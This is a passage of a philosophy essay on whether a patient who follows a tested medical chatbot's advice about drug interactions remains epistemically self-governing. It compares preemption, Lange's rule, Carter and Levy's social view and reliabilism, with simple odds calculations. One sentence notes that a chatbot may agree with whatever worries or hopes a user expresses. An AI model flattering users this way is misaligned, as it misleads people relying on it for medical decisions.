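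Preemption therefore requires the patient to accept every answer about interactions. To recognise the authority, the patient has to distinguish between systems and between subjects, but not between individual answers. In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini explains how Zagzebski can regard people who defer as self-governing. In Zagzebski's account, people govern themselves by reflecting conscientiously on their attitudes and reducing any conflict they feel among them. A patient who reflects on how poor their own guesses are can therefore decide to defer and still be self-governing in this sense.

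Tanesini objects that a feeling of harmony is a poor guide to whether beliefs are consistent or true, since wishful thinking can also produce it. A patient who badly wants the painkiller to be safe will feel no conflict when the chatbot says it is. The university's test gives the patient a better basis for deferring, because the result doesn't depend on how they feel.

Lange accepts that preemption is appealing, particularly for people who have no view of their own, but raises three objections that he thinks apply more strongly to AI than to human experts.

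The first is that an authority can make mistakes and may not have considered everything the user knows. An impressive record can lead users to assume the system has already considered their own reasons. The patient might assume the chatbot has allowed for their kidney disease even though they never mentioned it.

The second is that preemption can trap people who have learned to trust the wrong authority, because they set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt it. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it shapes what people see without their noticing and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. But chatbots can express doubt, although their wording doesn't always match their confidence.

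The third is that users give up their own reasons and get none in return. A doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis and stops thinking about the case no longer has medical reasons for believing it. This matters much less for the patient, who had no medical reasons to give up.

### Weighing the advice with everything else

Lange's alternative is that users should treat AI advice as one reason among others and combine it with what they already know. In practice, this comes down to a rule. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference if

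1. the question lies outside the subjects on which testers have validated the system,
2. there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors,
3. a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
4. the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, they should defer.

The first ground requires users to distinguish between subjects, and the second mainly requires them to distinguish between systems. The third and fourth can give users a reason from outside a single answer to doubt it. A patient who can't tell whether a reply is wrong can still notice that the pharmacist disagrees, or realize that they forgot to tell the chatbot about their kidneys. If none of the four grounds applies, Lange's rule permits the patient to accept the chatbot's advice, including wrong answers they can't detect.

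Lange presents this as an alternative to preemption, but for this patient the two views usually recommend the same thing. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour of its answer. If the patient is right 60% of the time and disagrees, they should divide those odds by 1.5, which leaves about 33 to 1, or 97%. They should therefore still follow the chatbot, as preemption requires. If an independent pharmacist who is also right 98% of the time disagreed with the chatbot, the odds would fall to even, and the patient would need to find out more.

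The views differ most when the user knows something the system doesn't. Lange's rule is better here, because the 98% figure describes the questions in the university's test and may not apply to someone with an unmentioned illness. A defender of preemption could answer that laypeople are poor judges of what matters and will override good advice for bad reasons. Experiments support part of this worry, since people are often wrong about answers they feel very sure of. To address this, Lange suggests telling the system about the omitted reason and asking for a new assessment. The patient then only has to know that they have kidney disease and that it might matter, not how it affects painkillers. This works less well if the chatbot tends to agree with whatever worries or hopes the user expresses.

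Lange admits that few current AI systems will easily meet the conditions for this kind of deference, which include sustained accuracy in a subject, ongoing checks and a way for users to notice reasons for doubt. Narrow systems that read medical images come closest, when they have been through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results. With the university's test, the chatbot would meet only some of these conditions.

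### Governing oneself through others

All the views so far treat dependence as something that self-governance has to survive. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), argue that the kind of epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, as well as on tools and technology. They reject the ideal, which they trace to Descartes, of a person who acquires knowledge unaided. In their view, people manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and institutions. (This is J. Adam Carter, not the Sarah Carter who wrote with Buijsman.)

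In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) argues for much of this in detail. He would replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", because the older term makes people think that good thinking is independent. People who rely on others well look for signs of competence, consider whether experts agree and whether the speaker shares their values, and notice when a claim is implausible, rather than just adopting the beliefs of those around them. They also rely on others to learn which questions have experts at all.

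Levy also criticises a stricter theory by Roberts and Wood, in which people who rely on an outside influence govern themselves only if they have made it their own by understanding it deeply. He objects that hardly anyone understands much of what they believe this deeply, including people who studied science at college. He adds that someone who did understand a subject that well would no longer be relying on anyone else, so the theory can't explain what it means to rely on others well. He notes that Roberts and Wood also offer a weaker condition, which requires only understanding why a source has authority. The patient meets that condition because they know that the chatbot did well on a test of the relevant questions.

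The social view therefore permits the patient to follow the chatbot. The patient needs some sense of which systems are reliable on which subjects, but other people can provide most of it, as the university did. In a single answer, the patient only needs to notice claims that are implausible or conflict with other sources. Anthropic's standard for its Claude models is close to this, since it allows people to depend on AI if their trust is sensitive to its reliability.

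The same habits can fail in a bad environment. If the university had tested the wrong questions, or chatbot companies had paid for a misleading label, the patient would have followed the signs of competence just as carefully and ended up with a worse adviser. Levy considers an environment where deceptive sources far outnumber reliable ones, and replies that reasoning on their own wouldn't help people there. It might protect them from some falsehoods, he argues, but it wouldn't give them truths, and they would need others even to discover that the environment was bad. This answers anyone who recommends relying only on oneself. It also implies that people can lose control of their beliefs through no fault of their own, and that the patient's self-governance depends partly on the university doing its job. The regress of vetters arises here too, since someone has to notice if the university doesn't.

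Heavy use of AI could also weaken the people the patient depends on. Lange warns that specialists who always defer to AI may lose the skill to check it. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students reviewed one another's work with AI prompts. When the researchers removed the prompts, the students' comments became shorter, more generic and more often in need of revision. The study didn't examine long-term effects, so it shows dependence on the prompts more clearly than a loss of skill. But if pharmacists came to repeat what they were told by the same chatbot the patient uses, the patient would lose the independent opinion that makes it reasonable to follow the chatbot.

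In an earlier paper on technologies that enhance thinking, Carter himself argued that extreme dependence can undermine a person's intellectual self-direction, although some extreme forms might be part of what makes a person autonomous. So supporting the social view doesn't mean approving of every kind of reliance, and its supporters still have to explain which kinds leave a person in charge of their own thinking.

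Tanesini offers one way to do so. In her account, a person is autonomous in believing something if they are answerable for it, meaning they can consider reasons for and against it. Someone who believes a thing purely because another person said so can still be autonomous, if they can consider reasons not to trust that person. A guru's indoctrinated follower can't do this, even if they can recite reasons for the guru's teachings. The patient can say why they trust the chatbot and what would change their mind, so they are autonomous. A second patient who follows it from habit may be autonomous too, if they could consider reasons for doubt but don't.

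Tanesini accepts this consequence. People can be autonomous in her sense and still hold careless or prejudiced beliefs. Her account is also harder to apply when a chatbot influences how people weigh reasons. Coeckelbergh (2025) doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs shaped by influences beyond their control. A patient who learned about chatbots' reliability only from a chatbot could give reasons for trusting it, but the chatbot would have supplied those reasons.

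### Reliability alone

The simplest view is that the patient's trust is justified because the chatbot is reliable, whether or not the patient knows it. This view derives from process reliabilism, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about how reliable eyes are.

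Koskinen describes a more cautious version that Durán and Formanek defend for computer simulations. On their view, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if someone can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can come from checks on the program, tests of whether its results stay stable when conditions change, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The patient could meet this standard by pointing to the university's test, whereas the simplest version wouldn't require them to know about it.

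That version requires no discrimination at any level, so it also permits the trust of a neighbour who uses the same chatbot because they like its logo. Both users are right about interactions 98% of the time, but the neighbour would have been just as happy with the rival or something much worse.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a well-known case against such views. A surgeon secretly implants a device in a man's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. The man doesn't know why he has these beliefs and never checks them. They are reliable, but many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. According to *Autonomous knowledge*, Tweedt's review of Carter's 2022 book on knowledge and technology, Carter similarly holds that knowledge also requires autonomy, so it must come about through the person and not because an external device compelled it.

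A reliabilist can reply that the neighbour isn't like the man with the implant, because nobody forces them to use the chatbot. The reliabilist can also explain what is wrong with the neighbour's trust by including how they chose the chatbot in the process being judged. Suppose one in four chatbots with an appealing logo is right 98% of the time and the rest are right 80% of the time. Believing the neighbour's chatbot gives the right answer 98% of the time, but picking a chatbot by its logo and believing it gives the right answer only 84.5% of the time. The patient's way of choosing is better, and a reliabilist can say so without mentioning self-governance.

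This reply helps, but the theory gives no way to decide whether the shorter or the longer process is the relevant one, which philosophers call the generality problem. The reply also complicates the case for reliability alone, since how the user chose the system now matters. Even then, reliability can show at most that the neighbour's beliefs are justified, not that their trust is self-governing, because someone who has no idea why they rely on a source isn't in charge of that choice, even if it turns out well.

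### What each view requires

| View | Between systems | Between subjects | Between single answers | May the patient follow the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring each answer | Not enough | Not enough | Required | No, without warnings of failure |
| Koskinen, on science | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough without someone responsible | Only by a looser everyday standard |
| Preemption | Required | Required | Not required | Yes, and they should |
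| Lange | Required | Required | Only through outside evidence | Yes, unless one of the four grounds applies |
| Carter and Levy | Required, with others' help | Required, with others' help | Only implausibility or conflict | Yes, if those others do their part |
| Reliability alone | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes, and so may the neighbour |

Research on appropriate reliance mostly applies the first standard, judging people one answer at a time. By that measure, the patient over-relies on the chatbot 18 times in 900 answers and never distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Buijsman and colleagues treat such results as evidence of lost competence, and so of lost autonomy. But on Lange's rule or the social view, the patient may have done nothing wrong in any of those 18 cases. If an experiment gives people wrong answers with no signs of error, their accepting those answers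 doesn't show that they have stopped governing themselves. To test that, researchers would have to change something the participants could find out, such as a system's published accuracy, and see whether they relied on the system less.

People can also respond to mistakes they can't identify. The patient knows that about one answer in 50 is wrong, and can decide in advance which questions are too important for those odds. Suppose a call to the pharmacist would catch any mistake. Calling is worthwhile if

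0.02 × harm from a wrong answer > trouble of calling

so the patient should call when a wrong answer would do more than 50 times as much harm as the call costs in trouble. With the rival chatbot, which is wrong 10% of the time, they should call when the harm is more than 10 times as great. A question about mixing a painkiller with a blood thinner may well pass both thresholds, and one about taking the pill with milk may pass neither.

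The patient can follow this policy without being able to spot wrong answers, but they need an accurate error rate and some idea of what could go wrong, and they have to weigh the risk against the pain in their knee. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the web page of a research project led by Levy and Carter, suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less problematic than deferring to them about values. The patient can leave the facts about the drugs to the chatbot and still decide for themselves how much risk to accept for a night without pain.
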